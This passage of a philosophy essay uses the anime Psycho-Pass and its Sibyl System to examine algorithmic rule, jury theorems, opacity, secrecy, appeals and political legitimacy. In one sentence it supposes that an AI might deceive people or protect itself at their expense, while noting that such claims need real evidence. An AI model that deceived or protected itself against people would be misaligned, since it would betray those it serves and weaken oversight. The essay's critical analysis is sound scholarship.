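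Finding people behind the algorithm doesn't necessarily make the government less worrying, even if people are more familiar than a machine. Danaher makes a similar point about real systems, which have programmers and managers behind the software. He argues that such systems can outgrow even their designers' understanding. If they don't, a small group of experts holds power, and the threat of algocracy (rule by algorithm) becomes a threat of epistocracy (rule by the knowledgeable).

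### Are 247 heads better than one?

The members could reply that no single brain rules Japan, and that a large group judges better than any of its members. Danaher mentions a mathematical result that sometimes supports this, the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem applies when judges vote on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, each has the same chance of being right, which is more than half, and their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. A majority vote then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

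Suppose each judge is right 60 per cent of the time and there are three of them. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, which is slightly better than one judge alone. The same calculation for larger groups gives impressive results:

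| Number of independent judges | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |
| 247 | 99.9% |

So 247 mediocre judges could make an excellent court. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only as often as a single judge, 60 per cent of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is independently right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 247 will be wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time.

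The members of real groups are usually only partly independent of one another. Suppose the members' shared abnormality makes them all wrong about the same one case in ten. In the other cases their errors are independent, and each member is right two-thirds of the time. Each is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is now right in only about 90 per cent of cases. Filling all 2,601 slots would not improve this, because the new members would be wrong about the same cases.

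The blind spot might be that people who feel little fear or guilt are bad at telling a terrified hostage from a dangerous one. The system nearly killed Chika Shimazu for being terrified. One asymptomatic person on a jury might usefully notice things that ordinary jurors miss, but a jury made up entirely of such people has no ordinary jurors to notice what asymptomatic people miss.

Sibyl's members are selected for one trait, but they keep their own personalities, as Kasei's changing habits show. On questions unrelated to feeling, their errors could be fairly independent. However, their brains are linked, and if they think together before deciding, one member's confident mistake can spread to the rest. Discussion may also make each member more accurate, and the series never shows which effect is larger.

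The series does not show the members voting. A Dominator displays a number rather than a yes-or-no verdict, and Condorcet's theorem applies only if there is a correct answer for the judges to find. Since nobody has said which crimes a Crime Coefficient covers, it is unclear what being right 60 per cent of the time would mean. The members can fairly say that many minds can judge better than one, but nothing they tell Makishima or Tsunemori shows that their own minds do.

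### Is it still a story about AI?

Many people who write about the series don't mention the human brains inside the Sibyl System. In *Is Justice Just Data?*, Lee (2026) calls the system "an all-seeing AI" and compares it with COMPAS and with PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen. A citizen in the series would describe the system in more or less the same way.

Siddiqui discusses the brains and places the system halfway between the biological and the mechanical. Siddiqui argues that it can still count as AI because the term has no universally accepted definition. The system seems to have the usual core features of AI: performing tasks without human intervention, making independent decisions, and learning and improving. It also plays the part of an AI in the story, because it represents people's fears about huge technological systems they have built and come to rely on.

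The argument from the definition is weak. A system made largely of human brains can hardly be said to work without human intervention. Even if the brains don't count as human because they have no bodies, the rest of the definition is too broad, since it also fits a central bank's interest-rate committee, which makes independent decisions and learns from its mistakes. The argument from the system's role is better, because citizens' experience of the system doesn't depend on whether it contains brains or only computers.

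The system's vices are human, which is an obvious objection to reading it as a warning about AI. Toma was a criminal before he was a ruler. He is vain and misses his books, and Misako Togane involves her family in her work. Their misrule shows the danger of giving unlimited power to remorseless people. An AI might also deceive people or protect itself at their expense, but the case for that has to rest on evidence from AI systems or an argument about how they work, not on Toma's behaviour.

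A chess hoax raises the same difficulty. In 1770, Wolfgang von Kempelen presented the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a human player hidden in its cabinet. It toured for decades and beat many opponents. Some spectators concluded that machines could play good chess. That became true about two centuries later, but the Turk's wins were not evidence for it.

Replacing the brains with computer chips and leaving the rest of the story unchanged is one way to sort out what carries over. Shimazu's terror would still give her a lethal score, Nobuo Okura's label would still ruin his life, and the population would still have no alternative when the helmets defeated the scanners. Estlund's question about what makes someone boss would apply to a computer as much as to Toma. But the claim that empathy gets in the way of good judgment would become irrelevant. Most of the worry about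 independence would also disappear, unless the chips all ran copies of the same program.

### Thought experiments and forecasts

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against a related mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Some people begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films recorded real events. But writers invent the events in a story, often to keep an audience interested. A writer also has to decide whether something happens, and can't just give it a 30 per cent chance as a forecaster can. A vivid story can become the starting point for people's estimates even when they know it is fiction.

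Adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to come true, even though it makes the story more convincing. A future like the one in *Psycho-Pass* would need remote mind-reading, linked brains, people the scanners cannot read, and a public that doesn't find out. If each had an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000.

The warning applies to the system's defenders as well as its critics. Serious crime fell in the show's Japan because the writers decided it would, so the drop is not evidence that constant scanning reduces crime, just as Toma is not evidence that AI is cruel.

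Using the series as a forecast requires evidence from outside it. Morrissy (2020), in *Psycho-Pass Writer, AI Researcher Discuss Fact vs. Fiction of Sibyl System*, reports an attempt to find some by Makoto Fukami, one of the writers, and the AI researcher Kō Ishiyama. Ishiyama said that AI and big data could already estimate how likely a person was to commit a crime. He thought that AI as advanced as the Sibyl System might be possible one day if scientists reverse-engineered the human brain. Outsiders can test the first claim, as they did with COMPAS. The second was a reasonable guess, but AI has since become far more capable without anyone reverse-engineering a brain. Fukami brought up a theory that the brain is like a radio receiver and that consciousness also depends on the rest of the body. If true, this would undermine his own plot, because the Sibyl System is made of brains removed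 from their bodies.

A thought experiment can be useful even if its premises never come true. It is a way to work out what would follow, or what people ought to think, if they were true. For example, people can consider whether they would plug into Robert Nozick's experience machine without anyone having to build it. According to Morrissy, Fukami said that Gen Urobuchi meant the series as a serious look at how such technology would affect every part of life. That sounds closer to a thought experiment than to a prediction.

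Thought experiments are good at refuting claims that something must always be so, because a single coherent counterexample is enough. Nakamura's argument against Ken Booth about security works this way. Nakamura also writes that the series confirms Michel Foucault's ideas about how power works in a surveillance society. The series can illustrate those ideas, but confirming them would require evidence from real societies. The series' writers knew Foucault's work well enough to have their characters mention him, so it is not surprising that the Japan they invented fits his ideas.

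A thought experiment can also mislead by making people react to the wrong thing. Brains in a secret basement are disgusting, and Toma is a criminal, so viewers may decide that the system has no right to rule before they have thought about why. It helps to imagine instead 247 kindly retired judges in a pleasant office, who score everyone in Japan and are usually right. The judges would be less repellent, but they would still need an answer to Estlund's question.

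## Judgments that give no reasons and allow no appeal

The brains under NONA Tower don't explain their scores, tell the public they exist, or hear complaints. If 247 kindly retired judges replaced them, the judges would still have to decide whether to do these things. Critics often say such a government lacks transparency, which can mean any of several faults, and correcting one can leave the others in place.

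A decision is opaque when people cannot understand its grounds, even if nobody is hiding anything. It is secret when someone hides how it was made or who made it. It is final when nobody can get it reconsidered.

### Opacity, secrecy and finality

Ordinary institutions often do only one of these things: withhold reasons, refuse appeals or hide who made the decision. An English jury gives no reasons for a guilty verdict, but everyone knows that jurors reached it, and the defendant can appeal. A football referee applies published rules in front of a crowd, but without video review nobody can reverse a penalty decision. Reviewers who turn down a research grant may be anonymous but give clear reasons, and the applicant may be able to appeal.

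| Decision | Opaque? | Secret? | Final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jury's guilty verdict | Yes | No | No |
| A penalty without video review | No | No | Yes |
| A grant refusal by anonymous reviewers | No | Yes, the reviewers' names | No |
| Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores | Yes | Yes, the formula | No |
| A Dominator's judgment | Yes | Yes, the judges | Yes |

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, citing his COMPAS risk scores among other reasons. Loomis knew the scores, but neither he nor his lawyer could see how the company had calculated them. He was able to appeal, but the appeal was less useful than it should have been because he couldn't check the calculation for mistakes. He lost, and the ruling let Wisconsin's judges go on using COMPAS.

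The Dominator gives an officer the target's Crime Coefficient and the action the gun will take. Nobody tells the officer or the target what raised the number, and it is unclear whether anyone knows. The system's 247 linked brains may know the reasons and keep them secret, or they may produce the number without any of them being able to explain it. Danaher allows for something like the latter when he notes that a group of experts may know more than they can tell.

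*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) separates "complexity opacity", which comes from statistical reasoning that even experts struggle to follow, from "proprietary opacity", where a company withholds its model or data. It counts both as defects of legitimacy. A court can order a company to hand over its formula, but that won't help anyone understand a formula that is too complex to follow.

The system also kills and lies to protect its secret. Choe is killed for filming the core, and Kagari for seeing it. According to an episode guide on TheTVDB, Chief Kasei then orders Ginoza to investigate Kagari's whereabouts, although she has killed him herself. Years later, at the end of *First Inspector*, the governor of Tokyo tells the public that domestic terrorists attacked the Public Safety Bureau, although the attack's organiser belonged to Bifrost, the secret gambling organisation.

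After Makishima's arrest, Kogami wonders how anyone will judge him, but Kasei has already taken the case away from the police. Makishima gets no trial. Instead, the Sibyl System invites him to join it.

### Danaher's argument against opaque rule

Danaher sets aside what he calls hiddenness, the covert collection and use of people's data, because that is mainly a question of privacy. His argument concerns opacity, and it goes like this:

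1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less room people have to do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher calls this a "threat" because it can develop unnoticed when a government adopts algorithms for their speed and accuracy. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. Someone who cared only about results might approve of mistreating witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, while a concern for procedure alone might lead someone to approve of a respectful process that reliably led to disaster. For Danaher, then, an opaque system's excellent results count in its favor, but its opacity is still a serious fault.

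Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. People used to stock warehouses by putting similar things together, so anyone could find the books. Amazon's "chaotic storage" puts each item wherever there is shelf space, and an algorithm plots the worker's route to it. The workers know what the system is for and roughly why it is efficient, but no human could keep track of it, and without the algorithm they couldn't find anything. Danaher fears that officials will likewise adopt one useful algorithm after another until nobody can follow how public decisions are made. The official guidebook's history of the Sibyl System fits this well, since the system began as a way of making employment tests more efficient.

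Danaher says that if the state is going to coerce people whom it regards as equals, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every detail. It isn't enough for them to know roughly what a system does, for example that it picks out likely tax evaders. Citizens in *Psycho-Pass* have only this rough knowledge. They know that the system finds people who are prone to crime and that stress is bad for their Hue.

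He gives three reasons why real governments will find it hard to do better. Companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets, and agencies fear that people will game a system they understand. Machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote and that may be impossible to put into words. Programmers also build new algorithms on top of old ones, so explaining one of them doesn't explain the decision.

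The first premise is the most open to doubt. Few people understand how a central bank sets interest rates, but most of us don't think its decisions are illegitimate for that reason. Danaher concedes that people already defer to experts, but calls this a compromise that we should improve on if we can. The case against the Sibyl System, whose Dominators can kill the people it judges, needs only a more modest premise, which is that the more a decision takes from someone, the more they should be able to find out about its grounds.

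Danaher's objection would apply even if the government published the name of every brain in the Sibyl System, because Okura still would not know what the system had found wrong with him.

### Would a human reviewer help?

Danaher looks for ways to keep the benefits of algorithms while involving people in the decisions again. Tax agencies are short of staff, and software can spot connections between accounts that officials miss. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated decisions could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, though he notes that programmers can build the same bias into the software.

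The obvious remedy is to have a human check the result. Since 1995, European data protection law has included a version of this, with exceptions, for decisions that significantly affect someone and rest solely on automated processing. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz have proposed a fuller set of rights: people should learn that an algorithm has singled them out, get a hearing where they can see the evidence and the logic applied to it, and be able to appeal to an impartial judge. Okura learned that a street scanner had flagged him, but he got no hearing or appeal.

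Danaher gives two reasons to expect little from human review. If no one can interpret the algorithm, the reviewer has nothing to review. If experts can interpret it, ordinary citizens and even courts will have to take the experts' word for what it does, which leads back to rule by experts.

Bifrost is the series' example of the second problem. It began as a unit for debugging the Sibyl System in its early days, but its members exploited the flaws they were supposed to find for profit. Since hardly anyone knew the unit existed, nobody was in a position to stop them.

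Still, Danaher seems too pessimistic about some kinds of error. A reviewer who can't follow how a system reached its answer may be able to see that the answer is wrong. Tsunemori didn't know how the system calculated Chika Shimazu's score, but she could see that Shimazu was a kidnapping victim.

His other proposals are less promising. Drugs or implants could make people cleverer, but probably not clever enough to follow billions of data points. Citizens could turn cameras on the authorities (sousveillance), but footage of officials following an algorithm's instructions would not explain those instructions. People could also use their own algorithms to interpret the state's. Danaher objects that they would have to trust whoever made these assistants, and might end up obeying two machines. The portable testers that citizens carry in *Psycho-Pass* are rather like these assistants. People can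 use them to check their own condition at any time, but the testers only repeat the system's judgment.

The last and most speculative idea is to integrate algorithms into human biology, which Danaher also doubts. The Sibyl System more or less does this by wiring human brains into its machinery, but only the people whose brains it contains have gained any say in its decisions.

### Who is wronged by an opaque ruler?

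Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that Danaher's argument oversimplifies. Opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only by leading to further wrongs, when rulers violate the public's rights or fail in their obligations to it.

Suppose nobody understands the software that controls a traffic light. If traffic flows and nobody gets hurt, it is hard to say what is wrong. But if the light never turns green for one village, the residents have a complaint, and the software's opacity matters because it stops them from finding out why and getting it fixed.

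Volkov then argues that the obligations opaque human rulers violate don't seem to bind algorithms in the same way. A minister who refuses to give reasons fails in a duty that a traffic light doesn't have. So the standards philosophers use to judge human governments apply with less force to algorithms. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need new arguments, but not that such rule is acceptable.

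The first half of this is convincing, and it explains why opacity is so much worse in a Dominator than in a warehouse. The Dominator's target can't answer the charge, and so loses any protection against a mistake. The second half is less worrying than it sounds, because somebody usually installed the algorithm. Although a traffic light has no duties to the villagers, the council does, and it can't escape them by buying software. There would be a real gap only if no person or institution were still responsible for the system.

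Volkov's point can't help the Sibyl System in any case, because its members are people. Toma gives Makishima reasons when he wants to recruit him, so he and his colleagues can owe citizens an explanation just as a minister can. They might prefer citizens to keep thinking of them as a machine, because people don't expect a machine to apologise.

### Explaining the system to everyone

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar thinks the state owes an explanation of its algorithms mainly to the whole political community, whereas most proposals assume it owes one to the person it has judged. He uses "legitimacy" more narrowly than most, for exercising power within proper limits, and "authority" for the right to exercise it at all. A democratic public grants that right and sets those limits, so it has to be able to check whether officials respect them. A reasonably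 competent citizen should therefore be able to follow the explanation.

One of his examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that averaged people's income over time and sent them automated demands to repay welfare benefits. In an invented case, a woman earns $26,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for six months with no earnings. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, even when she was out of work. Once she knows the rule, she can refute the demand with her payslips. Someone with a Crime Coefficient of 126 can't challenge the judgment in this way, because they have no rule to refute.

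Lazar also wants explanations to show whether a decision is robust, meaning that a small change in the data wouldn't have reversed it. Shimazu's score crossed the lethal threshold because of a fall down the stairs, so the system would do badly on this test.

He thinks even a ruler who gets everything right owes people reasons. He imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do very well. This person governs their own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The same is true of a community that follows pronouncements it can't interpret. The comparison suits the Sibyl System, which is named after a prophetess.

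In *Beyond Transparency* (*Journal of Politics*, October 2025), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk asks what kind of explanation would give citizens any power. One popular kind, the counterfactual, tells people what would have to change for them to get a different result. An immigration office might tell an applicant that she would have got her permit with more money in the bank. This is useful, but it also gives the state a new way of directing her life. Pamuk writes that "empowering subjection is still subjection", since the applicant can't tell whether the advice makes sense and has to follow it anyway if she badly needs the permit.

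Citizens in *Psycho-Pass* already know one counterfactual of this kind, that their scores would be lower if they were calmer. Knowing this helps them stay free, but it also gives the government some control over how they feel and puts the blame on them when they fail to relax.

Transparency is the usual alternative. An agency publishes its model's design and the weight of each factor, often with the help of a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Pamuk worries, much as Danaher does, that most people can't understand this material and so depend on experts, who often work for the companies that sold the system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was admirably open about a tool that scores the risk of child abuse, and researchers still disagree about whether it discriminates against Black or poor families. Pamuk thinks the county failed to give a public defence of the choices behind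 the tool, addressed to the families it affected most.

Pamuk calls this a system-level justification. Officials explain what they set the system up to achieve, which errors they decided to tolerate, and who has gained or lost from it. The public can then judge these choices by its own political values and punish those responsible.

The clearest example is the formula that British officials used to predict exam grades when A-levels were cancelled in 2020 because of Covid-19. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. The government said it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. This explanation was enough for people to see what had happened and why they objected to it. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil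 servant both left their jobs.

Pamuk uses the case to argue against Lazar's procedural standards. In Pamuk's view, the formula met them because it was properly authorised, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, yet the public was still right to be furious. This is a fair criticism of the standards, but Pamuk and Lazar are closer than Pamuk suggests. Lazar also thinks that explaining the whole system can be enough, and wants its values on the public record so that people can object to them.

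In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", which uses AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups. Officials revoked 1,400 visas in about six weeks, explaining almost nothing and showing the students no evidence. Pamuk thinks that publishing a list of suspicious phrases would mostly teach students to keep quiet. It would be more useful to know how officials defined support for terrorism, whether they looked equally hard for every kind, and how many innocent students they were willing to expel to catch one sympathiser.

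The same questions about the Sibyl System would embarrass the government. Why is the limit 100? Which crimes does it cover? How many harmless people has the government decided to lock up, and do most of them come from poor districts? Officials could answer these questions without explaining how the system works internally.

But even if someone had defended the system honestly and in detail on television, Shimazu would still have been on the floor with a gun pointed at her because of a wrong reading. A person misjudged by a tolerable system needs an appeal, and Pamuk's remedy only lets the public reject a bad system.

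### Secrecy and "Government House"

A ruler could be easy to understand and willing to hear appeals but still lie about who is ruling. The publicity condition forbids this by requiring that a government be able to announce its principles and the real basis of its power openly. Immanuel Kant proposed a version in 1795, holding that an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle would defeat itself once everyone knew about it. John Rawls made the condition part of his theory of justice in 1971. The Sibyl System clearly fails Kant's test, since its members kill people to keep their nature secret.

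Lazar defends publicity by comparing the authorisation of a government to consent to an operation. A patient who doesn't know what the operation is hasn't really agreed to it, and people who authorise a government without knowing what it is are in much the same position. The citizens of *Psycho-Pass* accepted what they thought was an impartial computer, and nobody asked them to accept Kozaburo Toma as part of it.

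Lazar also imagines a town that wants 1,000 litter wardens. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. She may well be a real warden, but she can't show it, and he thinks her order gives you no reason to obey. The Sibyl System has the reverse problem, because everyone recognises its officers and obeys them on the basis of an authority that doesn't exist.

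Publicity allows some secrets, such as the names of undercover police officers. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that the public should be able to debate and approve a policy of secrecy, even if it can't know the secret itself. Voters can decide whether they want undercover policing without knowing who the officers are. Sibyl's secret can't be approved this way, because asking voters whether they want to go on believing in a computer that doesn't exist would reveal that it doesn't exist.

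The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave a well-known defence of deceiving the public for its own good. As a utilitarian, he held that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he accepted that an action might be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, because other people would copy it badly or lose faith in useful rules. He added that it might be best to keep this opinion itself fairly quiet. Bernard Williams called the outlook "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. In this outlook, an enlightened few know the real reasons for the rules and give everyone else simpler beliefs that keep them well behaved.

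Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick's view in 2010 despite its name, and the general idea isn't absurd. If telling a cinema audience about a small fire would start a stampede, the manager may do better to announce a technical fault and ask everyone to leave.

The Sibyl System's members could argue that they are in the manager's position. When the helmets made the scanners useless, people rioted within days, and the truth about the brains might cause worse unrest. But the cinema audience will learn about the fire in ten minutes and can then decide whether the manager was right. The members have been lying for over 50 years and never intend to let anyone test their forecast that the public couldn't cope with the truth.

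They also have to consider the risk of being found out. If the secret had only a 2 per cent chance of leaking each year, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of leaking within 50 years. The lie is therefore more likely to delay the panic than to prevent it, and the delay makes things worse because people depend on the system more every year. Choe and Kagari have already been killed to protect the secret.

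Akane Tsunemori becomes one of the few people who know what the Sibyl System is when the system itself tells her. She is still reporting to it at the end of the first season, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Perfect World*. She keeps its nature secret because she has decided to leave the system in place for now.

Akane has good excuses for keeping quiet. She has no film to prove her story, and she has learned what the system is willing to do to people it considers a threat. Her silence is also less bad than inventing terrorists for the evening news. But she does more than keep quiet, because she goes on pointing a Dominator at people who believe an impartial computer is judging them, and she knows it isn't. Her reasoning is also much the same as that of the governors in Government House, because she decides on everyone's behalf that they couldn't handle the truth, although she handled it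 herself and went back to work. Her silence seems forgivable while she looks for a safer way to tell people, but much harder to defend if it is permanent.

### Is the officer's finger on the trigger an appeal?

Opacity makes appeals harder, as Loomis found. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* points out that people who can't understand an algorithm can't meaningfully contest its decisions about them, and that their complaints also work as "fire alarms" that alert its operators to failures. A ruler who allows no appeals loses these warnings, and Lethal mode ends them completely because it kills the people with the strongest complaints.

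Every legal system has to end appeals at some point. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1953 that he and his colleagues were "infallible only because we are final". But a case reaches them only after other judges have considered it, whereas a Dominator's first judgment is final.

Only the officer holding the gun can still intervene. Officers can decline to fire if the system wrongly condemns an innocent person, but the trigger locks if it wrongly clears a guilty one, as Tsunemori's did when she faced Makishima. Officers also cannot choose a gentler setting. Chief Kasei can switch a Dominator from paralysing to killing, but Random Curiosity's *「裁きの門」 (Sabaki no Mon)* took this as a hint that she was the Sibyl System herself.

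An officer's veto is useful only if the officer knows when to use it. Suppose 1,000 people get lethal readings and 100 of those readings are mistaken. An officer who knows only the reading and holds fire at random one time in ten will, on average, spare 10 of the 100 people the system misjudged and 90 of the 900 it judged correctly. To do better than chance, the officer needs information that the system lacks or ignores.

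Tsunemori lowers people's scores by talking to them. She did this with Shimazu, and in the first episode of season 2 she does it with a bomber, Akira Kitazawa, so that her Dominator will paralyse him instead of killing him. This is humane, and in practice it works like an appeal, because a person who was about to be killed is judged again.

This is still a poor substitute for an appeal. A successful appeal establishes that the first judgment was wrong, whereas Shimazu's lower reading only replaced the higher one, and Ginoza then paralysed her on the basis of it. An equally innocent hostage who couldn't calm down would have died, while a murderer who stayed calm would have had a low reading. The outcome also depends on which inspector turns up. Ginoza had the same veto as Tsunemori but didn't ask Shimazu any questions.

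Officers have reason to avoid using the veto. Defying an order in a dangerous situation is likely to stress an Inspector, and stress raises scores. Inspectors know colleagues who have become Enforcers that way. So the system can punish disobedience without anyone ordering a punishment.

Arata Shindo, one of the two new Inspectors in season 3, is the first Inspector the system has acknowledged as criminally asymptomatic, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki. At the end of *First Inspector*, he takes Koichi Azusawa, the Bifrost member who organised the attack on the Bureau, to the system's core. Azusawa asks to join the brains, as he has wanted to all along, but the system turns him down because he isn't asymptomatic. It then sets Shindo's Dominator to kill Azusawa, though his score calls only for paralysis. Shindo refuses to shoot and arrests him.

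This is real oversight, and it saves a man's life. But few officers could be better placed to exercise it than Shindo. He knows what the system is, he is standing in front of it, his prisoner is no longer a danger to anyone, and defying the system will not cloud his own score. Most officers meet their targets in places like alleys, with a few seconds to decide.

Shindo could also check the order against a rule. Lethal force starts at a score of 300, so anyone who knows the rule can see that 288.95 isn't enough. If the Dominator had announced a score of 310, he would have had no way of telling that anything was wrong.

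## Whether good results give a right to rule

Suppose the Sibyl System explained its scores, admitted that it is made of human brains, and heard appeals. It would be a much better ruler, but a citizen could still ask what gives it the right to rule. Its supporters can answer that it works, since Japan has food, jobs and very little crime while much of the world is at war.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think that appealing to good results answers the wrong question. Following Lazar, they ask who holds power, how those people use it and what they use it for. Good results concern what power is used for, while accuracy and fairness concern how it is used. None of these explains why these particular people should have it. For example, someone honest, caring and brilliant with money may have a friend who keeps gambling on risky investments. This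 person would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but has no right to take over the account.

Someone who thinks good results give a right to rule can reply that the friend mostly hurts himself, while a badly governed country has millions of victims. The example is a good reason to doubt that good results are enough, but it doesn't prove that they aren't.

### Five accounts of legitimacy

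Philosophers disagree about what gives a ruler the right to rule. The last account in this table comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

| Account | A ruler has the right to rule if | The Sibyl System as advertised | The Sibyl System as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | It governs better than any feasible alternative | Perhaps, if the only alternative is war | Doubtful, since nobody counts its mistakes |
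| Fair procedure | People have an equal say in its decisions, or in who makes them | No, it treats people alike but gives them no say | No, and its members can override the rules |
| Mixture | Its results and its procedures are both good enough | No, it has only the results | No |
| Consent | People freely agreed to it and knew what it was | Perhaps, for the first generation | No, nobody agreed to the brains |
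| Raz's account | People do what they already have reason to do better by following it than by deciding for themselves | Yes, on some subjects | On fewer subjects, and never when it kills |

The results account, which the philosopher Richard Arneson has defended, is the most favorable to the system, but it requires the system to produce better results than every feasible alternative. Civil war, as seen abroad, is the easiest alternative to improve on. Japan could also have kept the scanners as a health service and brought back trials, or limited every Dominator to paralysis, as Tsunemori once got the system to do with hers.

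People wanted the system, but their consent may not give it a right to rule. Siddiqui compares their bargain to Thomas Hobbes's social contract, in which frightened people give a sovereign power over them in return for an end to lawless violence. But Stone and Mittelstadt point out that valid consent has to be informed and voluntary, and that it isn't voluntary without a reasonable alternative. People born under the system never agreed to it. They have stayed in Japan, but the borders are closed and there is a war on the other side. David Hume rejected this kind of consent in 1748, using the example of a man who is carried onto a ship while asleep. The man doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying aboard when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

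Raz's account closely fits part of what the system does. A hiker who wants to get down a mountain alive already has a reason to take the safe path. If a guide knows the path and the hiker doesn't, the hiker will do better by following the guide's instructions, even without understanding them. Similarly, a citizen who wants to stay well and not hurt anyone might do better by accepting the system's advice about treatment.

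However, Raz thought this kind of authority was limited, so a government could have it over one person but not another, or on one subject but not another. The guide's knowledge of the mountain doesn't give her authority over whom the hiker marries. Raz also held that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well, and marriage and work are plausible examples. His account is also about instructions that help people act on their own reasons, whereas a Dominator in lethal mode gives its target no instructions.

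None of these accounts says that people's belief in a ruler is enough to give it a right to rule. Nakamura describes a scene in which Chief Kasei tells Nobuchika Ginoza that whether a system works perfectly matters less than whether people keep trusting that it does. This may be true of keeping order, but trust is a poor guide to legitimacy. As Stone and Mittelstadt note, people also trusted Enron and Volkswagen until they found out what the companies were doing.

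### The argument from dependence

The system's best defence doesn't need any of these accounts to be right about the past. It starts from the situation as Tsunemori finds it:

1. Japan now depends on the Sibyl System for food, work and order.
2. If the system fell, a great many people would die.
3. Nobody may cause that many deaths if they can avoid it.
4. So nobody may destroy the system now.
5. So the system has a right to rule.

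The first four steps are fairly convincing. When the helmets defeated the scanners, people rioted within days, even though the system had only partly failed. Tsunemori herself accepts the fourth step.

The fifth doesn't follow. Suppose a hijacker has killed the pilots and is the only person on board who can land the plane. The passengers shouldn't knock him out, and if he tells them to sit down and fasten their seat belts, they should. But he isn't the rightful captain. If he orders them to hand over their wallets, they have no duty to obey, because the landing doesn't depend on it. Once the plane lands, the police should arrest him.

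Stone and Mittelstadt discuss a real case with the same structure. The apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, but its police were still right to enforce the law against murder. Preventing murders justified that use of power without making the government legitimate.

A defender of Sibyl could use an argument from the philosopher Christopher Wellman to connect good results to a right to rule. Wellman argues that ordinary states may coerce people because this is the only way to rescue everyone from the dangers of having no state, and because the burden on each person is reasonable. Similarly, someone may take a stranger's car to get a dying man to hospital. If Wellman is right, a ruler who is necessary can have some right to give orders.

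But the right goes only as far as the rescue requires. The driver who takes the car to the hospital has to give it back afterward. Feeding Japan doesn't require anyone to lock up a five-year-old or assign people's careers. What people have to give up must also be reasonable, and a latent criminal can lose a whole life.

Another objection is that a ruler should not gain a right to rule by leaving nobody else able to. The system cites society's dependence on it, but it created much of that dependence by abolishing universities, making the courts obsolete and killing people who learned its secret.

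The objection is strong against the fifth step but not the fourth. If a doctor gets a patient addicted to a drug and stopping suddenly would kill her, she shouldn't stop suddenly, whoever is to blame. The doctor should help her come off it slowly and should lose his licence.

Dependence isn't always sinister. City dwellers depend on the water company, and nobody thinks it is wrong for the company to be useful. The difference from Sibyl is that the city can replace the company's managers without cutting off the water.

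An invented example shows why "don't destroy it" and "don't keep it" can both be right. Suppose that shutting the system down tomorrow would kill 100,000 people. Keeping it would kill 500 people a year, or 5,000 over ten years. Replacing it gradually over those ten years would kill 3,500 in total, including those the system kills in the meantime.

| Policy | Deaths over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Shut it down tomorrow | 100,000 |
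| Keep it | 25,000 |
| Replace it over ten years | 3,500 |

In this example, a person choosing only between the first two policies should keep the system. But anyone who can begin replacing it gradually should do so, and soon if the country is becoming more dependent on it every year.

The Sibyl System has little reason to change. Siddiqui uses the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's idea of a "state of exception", in which a government takes extraordinary powers during a crisis that never officially ends. In Siddiqui's reading, the system always presents a just and peaceful society as something still to come, because once it arrived, those powers would no longer be needed. The public may not push for change either. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, the more an institution becomes part of people's daily lives, the less willing they are to reconsider whether it is legitimate.

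### Security as domination

In these arguments, safety is a benefit and control is the drawback that comes with it. Nakamura thinks the two are harder to separate, and argues that security in *Psycho-Pass* is itself a form of domination.

The argument relies on Michel Foucault's idea of governmentality, the management of a population through knowledge about it. Foucault used "government" for any attempt to guide how people behave, including when nobody is forcing them. He distinguished this from domination, in which the weaker side has very little freedom to choose how to act.

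Tsunemori's mornings are a gentle example of government. Her holographic assistant, Candy, looks like a fluffy pink jellyfish. It reads out the colour of her Hue, counts the calories she ate yesterday, forecasts the city's stress level like the weather, and suggests a supplement. Nakamura notes that Candy's cuteness makes control look like care. Tsunemori's friends envy her as a "mental beauty" who stays clear without trying. Nobody threatens her, but she and her friends have learned to want what the system requires of them.

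In Yayoi Kunizuka's isolation facility, the control is no longer gentle. Screens show the inmates their latest readings, and if a reading worsens, sedating gas automatically enters the room. Inmates can avoid the gas by staying calm, so they learn to manage themselves.

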